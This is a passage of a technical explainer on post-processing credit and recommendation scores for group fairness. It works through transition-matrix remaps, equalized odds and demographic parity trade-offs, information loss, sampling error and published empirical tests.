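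With continuous scores, the lender can skip the bins and match quantiles. Let F_g(s) be the share of group g with scores of s or below, and let Q(p) be the score at percentile p of a target distribution shared by all groups. Then

new score = Q(F_g(s))

satisfies demographic parity at every cutoff. Someone at the 80th percentile of their group gets the score at the 80th percentile of the target.

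Sending each percentile of a group's scores to the same percentile of the target is a good choice because it minimizes the total distance the scores move. This result comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of rearranging one distribution into another with the least movement. A common target is the Wasserstein barycenter, the distribution with the smallest average squared transport distance from the groups' distributions. For two groups of equal size, it averages their scores at each percentile. If the 80th percentile is 0.7 in one group and 0.5 in the other, people at that percentile in both groups get 0.6. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* warns that such methods can be sensitive to outliers and to groups of very different sizes.

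For equal opportunity, Nandy and colleagues replace each person's score with its percentile among the positive cases in that person's group. In lending, the positive cases are the people who repay. Their new scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, so a cutoff of 0.52 accepts 48% of them in each group. A second transformation, the same for everyone, can return the scores to their original scale without changing who passes.

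In the running example, a lender using the fixed rule would refuse the lowest scorers in group 1's high bin until it had refused 60 repayers, which would lower the group's true positive rate to 48%. With the random version, the lender refuses 60 repayers and 10 defaulters. If lower scorers in the bin are more likely to default, the lender refuses more than 10 defaulters under the fixed rule for the same number of repayers.

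Nandy and colleagues tested both kinds of rule on a feature that suggests people to connect with, using frequent and infrequent users as the groups. The new scores were weighted 99% and the old ones 1%. The fixed rule for equal opportunity raised invitations to infrequent users by 5.7%, and the random rule for equalized odds raised them by 2.8%. Neither rule significantly changed the number of invitations to frequent users. The two rules were designed to meet different criteria, so the difference in results can't be attributed to randomness alone.

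### Why equalized odds usually needs randomness

Using people's original scores to choose who moves fails for equalized odds. Suppose the 70 lowest scorers in group 1's high bin are 50 repayers and 20 defaulters. If the lender moves them down instead of 70 random people, the high bin keeps 50% of group 1's repayers and 6% of its defaulters, compared with 48% of group 2's repayers and 8% of its defaulters. Group 1's new score is then too accurate to match group 2's, because choosing by original score discards too little information.

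The general reason is that any fixed cutoff puts a group at a point on its own ROC curve. The lender can satisfy equalized odds by placing two groups at a point where their curves cross, but if the curves don't cross, the only shared points are refusing everyone and accepting everyone. Small and colleagues add that with more than two groups, all the curves are very unlikely to cross at one point. Satisfying equalized odds for a whole score, rather than a single cutoff, is harder still because the curves would have to coincide everywhere.

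Rules more complicated than a cutoff rarely help. *Attainability and Optimality* proves that a fixed classifier satisfies equalized odds only if, for each outcome, the feature values it accepts have the same total probability in every group. A lender that treats everyone in a bin alike has eight ways to accept or refuse group 1's three bins. These accept 0%, 10%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the group's repayers. For group 2, the options are 0%, 8%, 44%, 48%, 52%, 56%, 92% and 100%. Only 0% and 100% appear in both lists, so the lender can treat the two groups' repayers equally only by accepting all of them or none.

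*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for overlapping groups, such as combinations of race and sex. A solution always exists with randomization, but without it the only rules that meet the fairness constraints may be trivial.

A fixed rule can work like a lottery if scores have enough digits. The lender could move down everyone in group 1's high bin whose score has a 0 or 1 in the sixth decimal place, which is about 20% of them. The same score would always get the same result, but the choice would be as arbitrary as a lottery.

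To produce equalized odds, randomness has to vary with the group and the score, as it does in a transition matrix. *Attainability and Optimality* trained models to predict a number, with a penalty for violating equalized odds, and compared models that received random noise as an extra input with models that didn't. On simulated data, a statistical test rejected equalized odds almost every time for neural networks without noise, and much less often for those with it. On real crime data, noise didn't bring this improvement to a linear model, where it is simply added to the prediction.

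### Fixed rules with weaker guarantees

A developer who can't use a lottery can meet a weaker criterion instead. *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification* (Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon, 2019) proposes FairScoreTransformer, which limits gaps in average scores rather than gaps at every cutoff. For demographic parity, each group's average score must be within ε of the overall average. For equalized odds, the same must hold separately among people with positive outcomes and among people with negative outcomes.

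The method finds the scores that meet these limits while staying as close as possible to the original ones, as measured by cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities. The solution is a formula. If r is the original score, the new score is

[1 + μ − √((1 + μ)² − 4rμ)] / 2μ

A positive μ lowers the score, a negative μ raises it, and a μ of 0 leaves it unchanged. With μ = 0.5, for example, scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.14, 0.38 and 0.69. For demographic parity, if the lender knows each person's group, everyone in a group has the same μ, so the order within the group doesn't change. For equalized odds, μ also depends on the original score. The method fits only one number per group for demographic parity and two for equalized odds, and it can use an estimate of group membership when the lender doesn't know the group.

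However, equal averages guarantee little at any particular cutoff. In the running example, the averaged scores meet this version of equalized odds exactly, with averages of 0.62 for repayers and 0.38 for defaulters in both groups, yet a cutoff of 0.75 excludes everyone in group 1.

Wei and colleagues compared the method with ten others on four datasets. It generally gave the best or nearly the best balance between accurate probabilities and equal average scores. For yes-or-no decisions it was usually competitive, but on the Adult income data some other methods left smaller gaps between groups.

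If the lender knows its cutoffs, *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* gives a fixed rule that equalizes acceptance rates at exactly those points. The rule chooses each person's new score from a grid of values, minimizing the squared distance from the original score plus a penalty for each cutoff that the new score is at or below. The penalties differ by group and can be negative. A positive penalty raises the scores of people just below the cutoff to above it, while people further away keep their scores, apart from rounding to the grid.

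Suppose the lender in the running example wants group 2's acceptance rate at a cutoff of 0.6 to match group 1's 35%. The rule takes the 170 people in group 2 whose scores are closest below 0.6 and raises their scores to the next grid value above 0.6. All 170 then have the same score, perhaps 0.61, so if the lender later raised the cutoff to 0.65, it would refuse all of them.

The method needs each person's group but no outcomes to set the charges, so it can use records of applicants the lender refused. Its error bound grows with the ratio of the squared number of grid values to the number of records. With 100 values, the lender would need far more than 10,000 records for the bound to be useful. If many people share an original score, the method adds a tiny amount of random noise to separate them, so even this rule is sometimes random.

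## What the remapping preserves and what it destroys

A garbling is a new signal made from an old one by adding randomness but no new information. Within each group, a remapped score is a garbling of the old score, because the lender can produce it from the old bin and a random draw without learning more about the applicant. This limits what any transition matrix can achieve, whichever fairness criterion the developer chooses.

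### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that signal B is a garbling of signal A exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their options and payoffs, can do at least as well with A as with B.

The relevant half of the theorem is that, within a group, no rule for the remapped score beats the best rule for the old one. To see why, suppose a lender has a rule for the remapped score, such as approving the high bin. A lender with only the old score could make the random draw itself, apply the same rule and get the same results on average. This amounts to choosing at random among fixed rules for the old score, which can't do better on average than the best of those rules.

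In the running example with 2,000 borrowers, suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit. The table gives the most the lender can earn from group 1, before and after the remap for equalized odds.

| Loss per default | Best rule | Profit, old score | Profit, new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Approve everyone | 450 | 450 |
| 0.5 | Approve middle and high | 350 | 330 |
| 2 | Approve high | 200 | 160 |
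| 7 | Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |

The two scores are equally good only when the lender would ignore them anyway.

The same argument applies to ROC curves. Any decision rule based on the new score is equivalent to a possibly randomized rule based on the old score, so its true and false positive rates lie in the region that the old score could reach. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that if the old score is the best possible estimate from the available features, no rule using those features can achieve rates outside this region.

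These limits apply within a group. Someone who sees scores but not groups can gain from a remap, because the matrix adds information about the group. Suppose two equally large groups each have half their members in a high bin and half in a low bin. In one group, everyone in the high bin repays and everyone in the low bin defaults, and in the other group it is the reverse. A lender who doesn't know the group learns nothing from the score, but swapping the second group's bins makes the score predict repayment perfectly. In the running example, the remap instead lowers the AUC for both groups together from 0.81 to 0.79.

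### How much information each criterion costs

Equalized odds makes the new score equally informative in every group, so it must be a garbling of each group's old score. If repayment rates rise from bin to bin in the old score, no group's new AUC can exceed the lowest group AUC under the old score.

Group 2's old score is a garbling of group 1's, so the lender could leave group 2's scores unchanged. Group 1's AUC falls from 0.825 to 0.788, the same as group 2's. In the first loan example, where the ROC curves cross, neither group's score is a garbling of the other's, so both groups' scores lose information.

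Who bears the loss depends on the cutoff. At the strict cutoff, it falls mainly on good applicants, because 240 of group 1's repayers get loans instead of 300, while group 2's figure stays at 120. At the lenient cutoff, the lender loses money on bad loans, because 260 of group 1's defaulters get loans instead of 200, while the number of group 1's repayers who get loans rises from 450 to 460.

A score can satisfy demographic parity without losing any information within a group. *Privacy Preserving Signals* (Strack and Yang, 2023) characterizes every signal that has the same distribution in all groups. Each such signal is a garbling of people's percentiles within their own group, with ties broken at random and the percentiles possibly rearranged differently in each group. If the outcome is yes or no and the lender has no preference between groups, the percentile without rearrangement is the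 best of these signals for any decision. *Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) proved a similar result earlier for features that predict the outcome perfectly. *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier* (2025) extends the approach to signals that may reveal a limited amount about protected information.

Anyone who knows a person's group can convert the percentile back into the old score, so group 2 would keep its AUC of 0.788. The 200-move solution that raises group 2 is the same percentile score cut into three bins at the 35th and 65th percentiles. It lowers group 2's AUC to 0.750, entirely because the bins are coarse. Converting scores to percentiles doesn't help with equalized odds, because it leaves each group's ROC curve unchanged.

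Strack and Yang suggest that regulators could apply this result by letting a lender predict repayment with any model and any data, but requiring it to base its decisions on percentiles within each group. The regulator could check compliance from the decisions alone, without knowing the lender's costs.

### Levelling down

At the strict cutoff, equalized odds takes loans away from 60 repayers in group 1 and gives none to anyone in group 2. Philosophers call this levelling down. Derek Parfit made famous the objection that equality achieved this way makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

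Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down by default. In their cancer screening example, a developer can equalize detection rates by missing more cancers in the group the model serves better, which does nothing for patients in the other group.

How bad this is depends on how the decision affects people. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, distinguish what is predicted about a person from how much the resulting decision benefits them. In their lending example, a loan helps someone who can repay it and harms someone who can't. Of the 70 people in group 1 whom the lender now refuses, 60 lose a loan they would have repaid and 10 avoid a debt they would have defaulted on. If the high bin led to job interviews instead, and everyone would benefit from one, all 70 would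 be worse off.

The strongest defence of the remap is that places are often limited, so what one group loses can go to the other. Suppose the lender has money for 530 loans, which is the number of people in the two high bins before the remap. Afterwards those bins hold only 460 people. The lender offers the other 70 loans by lottery to the 880 people now in the middle bin. On average 35 go to each group, which leaves group 2 with 35 more loans than before and group 1 with 35 fewer. Equalized odds still holds, because the lottery uses only the new score. However, the number of good loans falls from 420 to about 386.

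Another defence is that the lender wrongs group 2's repayers by giving them worse odds than group 1's repayers, and should stop even if nobody gains. This argument is somewhat convincing when the lender caused the difference, for example by collecting less information about group 2. It is much less convincing in cancer screening, where equal treatment means missing tumors.

Hardt and colleagues' argument that the loss encourages better predictions works only if the developer bears enough of that loss. If each default loses the lender in the example 2 units, the lender gives up 40 units of profit, which may be less than the cost of better data. The 60 applicants who were refused but would have repaid have more reason to want a better model, but they can't build one.

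Even when equality helps someone, it may not help the group it was meant to protect. Strack and Yang consider a seller who knows what each customer would pay and charges exactly that. A law then requires the same distribution of prices in two equally large groups, one of which values the product more at every percentile. If no customer values the product at more than twice what another does, the seller does best by pairing customers at the same percentile of each group and charging both the lower of their values. All the gains go to the group willing to pay more, while such laws usually aim to protect the other one.

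Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down is rarely justified in practice and propose minimum rates instead. For example, a developer might require a true positive rate of at least 60% in every group. This constraint is linear, so it can be added to the same optimization. In the running example, the lender would leave group 1 unchanged and move 120 people in group 2 from the middle bin to the high bin. Of these, 30 would repay and 90 would default.

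Both groups then have a true positive rate of 60%, and nobody loses a loan. But group 2's false positive rate rises from 8% to 20%, and wrong decisions rise from 440 to 500, compared with 490 under equalized odds. A remap can't add information to group 2's score, so the lender raises that group's true positive rate by accepting a higher false positive rate. This could be a good trade in screening, where a false alarm may mean only a second scan, but in lending it causes 90 more people to default in order to give loans to 30 more who would repay.

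The levelling-down objection therefore seems right about equalized odds at the strict cutoff when the lender can make any number of loans. The remap is easier to defend when places are scarce, or as a temporary measure while the lender improves its data.

### Better data for the worse-predicted group

Suppose the lender finds new information about group 2, perhaps rent payments, that makes group 2's scores as informative as group 1's. Then 60% of group 2's repayers and 10% of its defaulters are in the high bin, and equalized odds holds without any remapping.

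| Approach, approving the high bin | Group 1 repayers approved | Group 2 repayers approved | Wrong decisions in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old score | 300 | 120 | 440 |
| Remap for equalized odds | 240 | 120 | 490 |
| Better data for group 2 | 300 | 150 | 425 |

A partial improvement also helps. If the new information moves group 2's point at the strict cutoff from (0.08, 0.48) to (0.09, 0.54), the lender can keep 90% of group 1's approvals instead of 80%.

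Better data may not exist, however. Weerts and colleagues imagine a disease that is equally common in two groups but more often has no symptoms in one of them, so even the best available test finds fewer cases in that group. Demographic parity would require giving more of that group's members a treatment with severe side effects, without any evidence about which of them are ill. Finding the missing cases would require a better test.

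### What survives

No remapping matrix changes the trained model, so the lender can revise or drop the matrix without retraining and can still use the original scores for other purposes.

The equality between groups holds at every cutoff if the lender draws scores within each new bin the same way for everyone. It also holds after later steps that use only the new score, such as rounding, a second lottery or a formula for credit limits, because these steps treat people with the same score alike.

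Equalized odds is defined here by the outcomes the lender recorded. Weerts and colleagues mention clerks who are more lenient about repayment deadlines for men, so the records contain more late payments by women. Women who would have counted as repayers under the men's deadlines are recorded as defaulters, and equalized odds doesn't protect them.

Repayment rates that rise from bin to bin also survive if the developer makes this a constraint, as Hsu and colleagues do.

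### What is lost

The remap weakens the order between people. In group 1, someone from the high bin has a 20% chance of ending up level with someone from the middle bin. This matrix never reverses the order of two bins, but others can. If a matrix moves 20% of the middle bin up to the high bin and 20% of the high bin down to the middle, then 4% of pairs with one person from each bin change places. The original order inside a bin also disappears if the lender draws new scores at random within it.

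The remapping can do more damage to comparisons between groups. An applicant in group 1's high bin has an 86% chance of repaying. If the random draw moves them to the middle bin, they get the same score as members of group 2 who have a 25% chance.

Remapping can also destroy calibration. To meet demographic parity, the lender moves 170 people in group 2 from the middle bin to the high bin, which already holds 180, and the repayment rate there falls from 67% to 46%. If the lender still reads a high score as a two-in-three chance of repayment, it will underestimate its losses.

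The equalized odds remap happens to leave group 1's rates at 14%, 50% and 86%, because equal numbers enter the middle bin from above and below. The middle score is still right on average, but it now covers a much wider range of people:

| Old bin of people now in group 1's middle bin | People | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 14% |
| Middle | 300 | 50% |
| High | 70 | 86% |

A lender can restore calibration by estimating the repayment rate in each new bin and using that rate as the score. If it estimates the rates separately for each group, the groups' high bins get different scores, and equalized odds no longer holds at every cutoff. If it pools the groups, the high bin's score becomes 0.78 for everyone. This keeps equalized odds but understates repayment in group 1 and overstates it in group 2.

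Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that such a mismatch is unfair. In ordinary hiring, he points out, we don't regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and he sees little reason to judge algorithms differently. Even if that is right, the lender still needs accurate repayment rates to set interest rates and reserves.

Finally, the remapping hides each person's old score. Someone who sees only a middle score in group 1 can't tell which of the three old bins the person came from. An auditor who has the matrix can still work out how many people in the group were in each old bin. For example, group 1 has 280 people in the new low bin on average, and all of them are from the 80% of the old low bin who stayed, so the old low bin must have had 350. The lender should therefore keep the old scores, which it also needs for recalculating the matrix later.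 It should not share them with whoever makes the decisions, since anyone who has them can ignore the correction.

### Combining the score with other information

The groups' true positive rates can become unequal if a later step uses anything besides the new score. For example, the lender might approve people in the high bin only if their income is above some level. If 90% of the repayers in group 1's high bin and 60% of those in group 2's pass the income test, the true positive rate falls from 48% in both groups to 43% in group 1 and 29% in group 2.

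A second model that takes the new score along with the features the first model used can reconstruct most of the old score and undo the garbling. The simplest protection is to combine all the information first and then remap the final score.

For demographic parity, Strack and Yang also suggest computing percentiles separately for each group and each value of the extra information, such as income. Among people with the same income, the scores then have the same distribution in every group. Overall acceptance rates can still differ between groups if their incomes differ, so this option suits cases where the law or the lender accepts income as a legitimate reason for a difference.

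### Subgroups

A matrix that equalizes two groups can leave large gaps between subgroups within them. Suppose group 1's repayers are 250 women and 250 men, and 100 of the women and 200 of the men are in its high bin. In group 2, 48% of repayers of each sex are in the high bin.

| Repayers in the high bin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 women | 40% | 32% |
| Group 1 men | 80% | 64% |
| Group 1 overall | 60% | 48% |
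| Group 2, each sex | 48% | 48% |

The women in group 1 were already less likely to get a loan than anyone in group 2, and the correction lowers their chances further because group 1 as a whole was more likely to get one. An audit that compared only the two groups would miss this, since it would find them perfectly equal.

To prevent this, the developer can treat every combination of race and sex as a separate group with its own matrix. Small and colleagues did so in their COMPAS test, with two races and two sexes. But for equalized odds, the new score must then be a garbling of all four old scores, so it can be no more informative for any group than the least informative old score. Each matrix is also estimated from fewer records.

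### Users who know the group

After the equalized odds remap, 86% of high scorers in group 1 repay, compared with 67% in group 2. Among middle scorers, the figures are 50% and 25%. A lender that knows which group applicants belong to therefore has a financial reason to treat applicants with the same score differently.

According to Reich and Vijaykumar, if a bad loan costs k times as much as a missed good one, such a lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is at least k/(k + 1). With k = 3, the cutoff is 75%, so the lender approves group 1's high bin and nobody in group 2. The true positive rates are then 48% for group 1 and 0% for group 2. With k = 0.5, the cutoff is 33%, so the lender approves the top two bins in group 1 but only the high bin in group 2, and the rates are 92% and 48%.

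Calibration within each group would remove this incentive, but it conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ between groups. A lender that wants equalized odds therefore has to apply the cutoff automatically or hide each applicant's group from its loan officers, although officers who meet applicants in person can often guess the group.

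## Estimating the counts and testing the result

The examples so far treat the number of people in each bin as known. In practice, a developer estimates these counts from past cases and then applies the matrix to new people. The constraints hold exactly only for the past cases used to solve for the matrix.

In the running example with 2,000 borrowers, the 0.8 in group 1's matrix depends on group 2's true positive rate of 48%, which comes from 250 repayers. The standard error of that rate, the typical distance between a sample figure and the true one, is 3.2 percentage points. Suppose group 2's true rate is 45% and group 1's is 60%, as recorded. The lender will then accept 48% of future repayers in group 1 and 45% in group 2. The gap on the original records is still zero, so testing on them can't reveal this difference.

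### Sampling error in one bin

If a bin holds a share p₁ of group 1's repayers and p₂ of group 2's, and the sample has n₁ and n₂ repayers, the standard error of the measured gap is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Suppose the true share is 0.02 in both groups and the developer has 500 repayers from each. The standard error of the estimated gap is √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or about 0.009, which is close to a tolerance of 0.01. Each group has about 10 repayers in the bin, and a difference of six people exceeds the tolerance. A difference at least that large occurs about one time in five, even though the true gap is zero.

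Hsu and colleagues advise setting the tolerance above the sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many records. For equalized odds, the relevant sample size is the number of repayers or defaulters in the smaller group, which can be far smaller than the full dataset.

Limits on cumulative shares are harder to verify, because they concern larger shares. At a cutoff that accepts half of all repayers, with 500 repayers in each group, the standard error of the gap is 3.2 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 20,000 repayers in each group.

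### Why the worst bin looks worse still

Hsu and colleagues judge a score by its largest gap in any bin. With 50 bins like the one above and no true gap in any of them, the largest measured gap is typically about 0.022. That is more than twice the tolerance and more than each bin's entire share of repayers. Errors in a single bin are as likely to favor one group as the other, but the maximum always picks out the biggest error. The developer would need about 2,400 repayers in each group to reduce the typical largest gap to 0.01.

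The same thing happens when a developer summarizes differences across many groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries overstate the true disparity because they ignore sampling error, especially when some groups are small. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) warns that this can lead to unnecessary corrections that make a model less accurate for everyone. It gives a simple remedy for one summary, the variance between groups, which is to subtract the average squared standard error and count a negative result as zero.

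Suppose four groups have 100 repayers each and measured true positive rates of 42%, 46%, 50% and 54%. The standard deviation between groups is 5.2 percentage points. After the correction, it is just over 1 point, so most of the apparent disparity could be due to chance.

A maximum has no equally simple correction, and bootstrap intervals for these summaries can be badly wrong. A permutation test is safer. The developer shuffles the group labels among repayers a thousand times, recalculates the worst gap each time, and checks whether the observed gap is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones. The same test works for defaulters.

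Another option is to test the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative shares at any cutoff. Nandy and colleagues used it to measure unfairness in their simulations. With 500 repayers in each group and no true difference, the distance exceeds 0.086 about 5% of the time.

### Separate records for training, fitting and testing

A model usually separates positive from negative outcomes better on its training records than on new ones, so a matrix fitted to the training records corrects a pattern of scores that new applicants won't have.

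*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, by Narla, tests a related method, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which chooses cutoffs for each group and randomizes between them where necessary. On a small set of student records, a random forest classified its training data perfectly. Cutoffs fitted to the same data raised the gap in positive prediction rates between groups from 0.235 to 0.363 on new records. When Narla set aside a quarter of the training data for choosing the cutoffs, the gap fell to 0.007.

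Holding out data leaves fewer records for each step. In all four comparisons using logistic regression and gradient boosting, which fit their training data less closely, held-out cutoffs shrank the gap less than the original cutoffs did.

A developer with enough data should split it three ways, using one part to train the model, one to solve for the matrix and one to test the result. The second part should also be used to choose settings such as the tolerance and the number of bins. If the developer keeps adjusting these settings until the test result looks good, the test records are no longer independent.

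The second part needs to be large even if the model is good. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* proves, for its own fixed rule, a limit on the remaining unfairness that depends on the calibration sample and not on the original model's quality.

### Nearly empty bins

If a bin should hold three of a group's repayers on average, a sample has a 5% chance of containing none. With 50 such bins, two or three will probably be empty. If the average is 10, each bin's chance of being empty is below 1 in 20,000. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* finds the same exponential pattern and warns against fine intervals when samples are small or one group is much smaller than the other.

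Nearly empty bins also give the solver too much freedom. An empty bin adds nothing to the movement cost, so the solver can fill its row with any probabilities, and a future applicant who lands there could be moved to almost any bin. If the developer doesn't merge the bin with a neighbor, they should give it a copy of the neighbor's row.

Leaving small groups out of the test makes the results more stable but hides how the system treats them. It is better to report their results with each group's size and an uncertainty interval.

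### Mistaken group labels

Counts can also be wrong because the records put people in the wrong group. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) ask when Hardt and colleagues' yes-or-no method still helps if the developer fits it to mistaken group labels. They assume that there are two groups, that there is enough data to ignore sampling error, and that the lender knows each applicant's true group when it applies the rule.

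They need two conditions:

- Among people with the same outcome and true group, mistakes in the label are unrelated to the original decision.
- For each outcome, the shares of mislabelled people in the two groups add up to at most 1, and neither share is 1.

Under these conditions, the correction can't increase the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates. If the shares add up to less than 1, it shrinks any existing gap.

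Suppose the lender in the running example approves only the high bin, and its records have the wrong group for a random 20% of borrowers. The repayers recorded in group 1 are then 400 real members and 50 people from group 2, and their apparent true positive rate is (240 + 24)/450, or 58.7%. The rate recorded for group 2 is (60 + 96)/300, or 52%. The gap appears to be 6.7 points instead of 12, so the lender corrects too little. The best solution for these records keeps 89% of group 1's approvals instead of 80% and changes almost nothing else. When applied to people's true groups, it gives loans to 53% of group 1's repayers and 48% of group 2's.

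If the lender also uses the mistaken labels when it scores applicants, the true gap is about 8 points, but an audit that uses the same labels will show no gap.

The first condition is harder to meet. It is plausible when someone guesses gender from height and the model predicts job performance from grades. It is less plausible when the guess and the model both use the same information, such as an address. Awasthi and colleagues show that even a moderate violation can make the correction increase the gap. In one experiment on the Adult income data, they mislabelled only people whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly, and the gap grew sharply at moderate error rates.

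They also tried a realistic case with 1,885 people, predicting drug use and guessing gender from two personality traits. The gender guesses were wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, the correction still reduced the gap in true positive rates from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the gap in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the false positive gap rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. It also rose when they used people's true gender, so the likely cause is the small sample.

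Some auditors have only estimated probabilities of group membership. According to *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a key factor in these auditors' measurement error is whether group and outcome are still related among people with the same estimated probability. An auditor can check this by asking a random subsample of people which group they belong to.

### Outcomes shaped by the old ranking

In a recommender system, people click more on items near the top of a list, partly because they see them first. If the old model ranked one group lower, that group's items have fewer recorded clicks than they would have received at the top. A matrix fitted to these clicks counts some good items as bad.

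Nandy and colleagues correct the counts before solving for the matrix. Let w_j be the probability that an item gets a click in position j, given that it would have got one in position 1. For each group, bin and position, they divide the number of clicks by w_j and reduce the number of non-clicks so that the total stays the same.

Suppose 100 items from one group appeared in position 3 and got 20 clicks, and w₃ is 0.5. The corrected counts are 20/0.5 = 40 clicks and 60 non-clicks. If 100 items from another group appeared in position 1 and got 40 clicks, the two groups' items were equally appealing, even though the second group got twice as many clicks before the correction.

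The correction assumes that position has the same proportional effect on every item, and that an item that gets no click at the top would get none lower down. It can also give impossible counts when data is sparse. If 60 of the 100 items in position 3 had got clicks, the formula would give 120 clicks and −20 non-clicks, so the developer should add up counts over positions before using them.

The cleanest way to estimate w_j is to shuffle the list at random and compare click rates by position. Without shuffling, the estimate is too low because items lower in the list are usually worse, so the correction adds too many clicks. But shuffling gives users bad recommendations. Nandy and colleagues instead compare neighboring positions, weighting the items so that their scores have the same distribution in both, and multiply the resulting ratios down the list.

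This method can't solve the similar problem in lending, because a lender has no repayment records for the people it refused and so has no count to scale up. The matrix then equalizes the groups' rates among past borrowers but may leave a gap among applicants.

### Held-out results from Hsu and colleagues

Hsu and colleagues tested their matrices on six American Community Survey tasks in western states, using 20 random splits of the data for each. They aimed to halve every gap. The table shows the averages on test records before and after the remap, with each gap measured in the worst bin.

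| Task | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive rate parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8907 → 0.8902 | 0.0172 → 0.0126 | 0.0362 → 0.0231 | 0.199 → 0.151 |
| Poverty | 0.8319 → 0.8316 | 0.0246 → 0.0154 | 0.0396 → 0.0226 | 0.131 → 0.117 |
| Public coverage | 0.7932 → 0.7924 | 0.0300 → 0.0204 | 0.0403 → 0.0236 | 0.159 → 0.144 |
| Travel time | 0.7439 → 0.7437 | 0.0313 → 0.0208 | 0.0404 → 0.0268 | 0.174 → 0.148 |
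| Mobility | 0.7413 → 0.7412 | 0.0183 → 0.0149 | 0.0469 → 0.0327 | 0.197 → 0.174 |
| Insurance | 0.7183 → 0.7182 | 0.0603 → 0.0322 | 0.0676 → 0.0579 | 0.373 → 0.205 |

All 18 gaps shrank, and AUC barely fell. In 10 of the 18 comparisons, the p-value is the lowest possible with 20 trials, so the gap must have shrunk in every trial. The trials reuse the same records, however, so they are not independent.

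The equalized odds gap fell by between 14% and 43%, and the predictive rate parity gap by between 9% and 45%. Sampling error probably explains much of what remained, since part of any worst-bin gap is noise that no matrix can remove. Hsu and colleagues also solved for the matrix on the same records they used to train the model, which may have made the correction less accurate.

These figures use expected assignment, the average of many draws, so they leave out the random variation in a single set of draws. The comparison with the method of Pleiss and colleagues used individual draws. There, the predictive rate parity gap fell only from 0.141 to 0.132, even on the records used to solve for the matrix, although the target was at most half the original gap. A developer should therefore simulate many complete sets of draws and report how much the gaps vary.

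The loss of AUC was tiny here, but it may be greater for larger corrections, because the original gaps were small and the remap removed only part of them. In the running example, removing a 12-point gap lowers group 1's AUC by nearly 0.04.

### The LinkedIn test

Nandy and colleagues' live experiment on connection recommendations is the best field evidence for the method. They fitted the rules to two weeks of data. Accepted invitations for infrequent users rose by 2.26% with the equalized odds remap and 4.85% with the equal opportunity rule. Invitations sent rose slightly more in both cases.

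The result shows that a company can run a remap at scale without obvious harm to the product. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because the published figures don't include the gap in equalized odds before and after the remap. The paper also reports no significant change for frequent users, but it gives no interval that would rule out a small loss.

### When a correction makes the gap worse

Narla applied ThresholdOptimizer to 21 combinations of model and dataset, in fields including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Imposing demographic parity reduced the gap in positive prediction rates between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was below 5 points.

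Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. Narla measured the difference between the most and least favored groups of any size, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap seemed to rise from 0.545 to 0.714, but it fell from 0.385 to 0.187 among groups with at least 30 test records. With that minimum group size, 13 of the 14 cases improved, and the last improved when Narla chose the cutoffs on held-out data.

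There is less evidence on small gaps. The four cases come from two lending datasets, and in one of the three failures the gap rose only from 0.018 to 0.019. The clearest failure was in agricultural lending, where the gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031. Still, a developer should check that the original gap is larger than sampling error before correcting it, since fitting a matrix to noise can create a gap.

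Narla also found that checking only the ratio of rates between groups can miss a drastic change in the predictions. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction made the rates almost equal, but it raised them from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of the rise came from the software's objective, which weights errors on defaulters and repayers equally however rare defaults are.

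Identical runs gave different results until Narla set the random seed in the prediction step. Setting the seed for the underlying models wasn't enough.

### Who bore the errors

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (*Fairness Theatre*, 2026) tested six corrections on a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programs. None was a transition matrix, but their failures are worth testing for with any method. The positive prediction is that a student will complete the program, so a false positive is a struggling student whom advisors never contact.

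The test set had 42,138 students. One method narrowed the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 by predicting success for nearly everyone. The false positive rate rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. The gap in false positive rates also narrowed, so both parts of equalized odds improved. But advisors missed far more struggling students of both sexes.

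Another method assumed that the smaller group was the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often than for domestic students. The method applied all 706 changes to international students, and their false positive rate rose from 56% to 77%. A transition matrix avoids this mistake because its constraints treat the groups symmetrically and don't require naming a disadvantaged group.

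A third method nearly equalized the rates of predicted success by lowering them to about 50%. The college would then have to contact about half of its students, but its advisors could handle perhaps 8% to 25%.

McConvey and colleagues ran these tests on a replica of the college's system and simplified several of the methods, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Small groups also make the estimates imprecise. Only 42 students in the test set had an unknown or nonbinary gender, and 18 of them succeeded, so the group's true positive rate of 67% had a 95% interval from 43% to 88%.

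### Monitoring after launch

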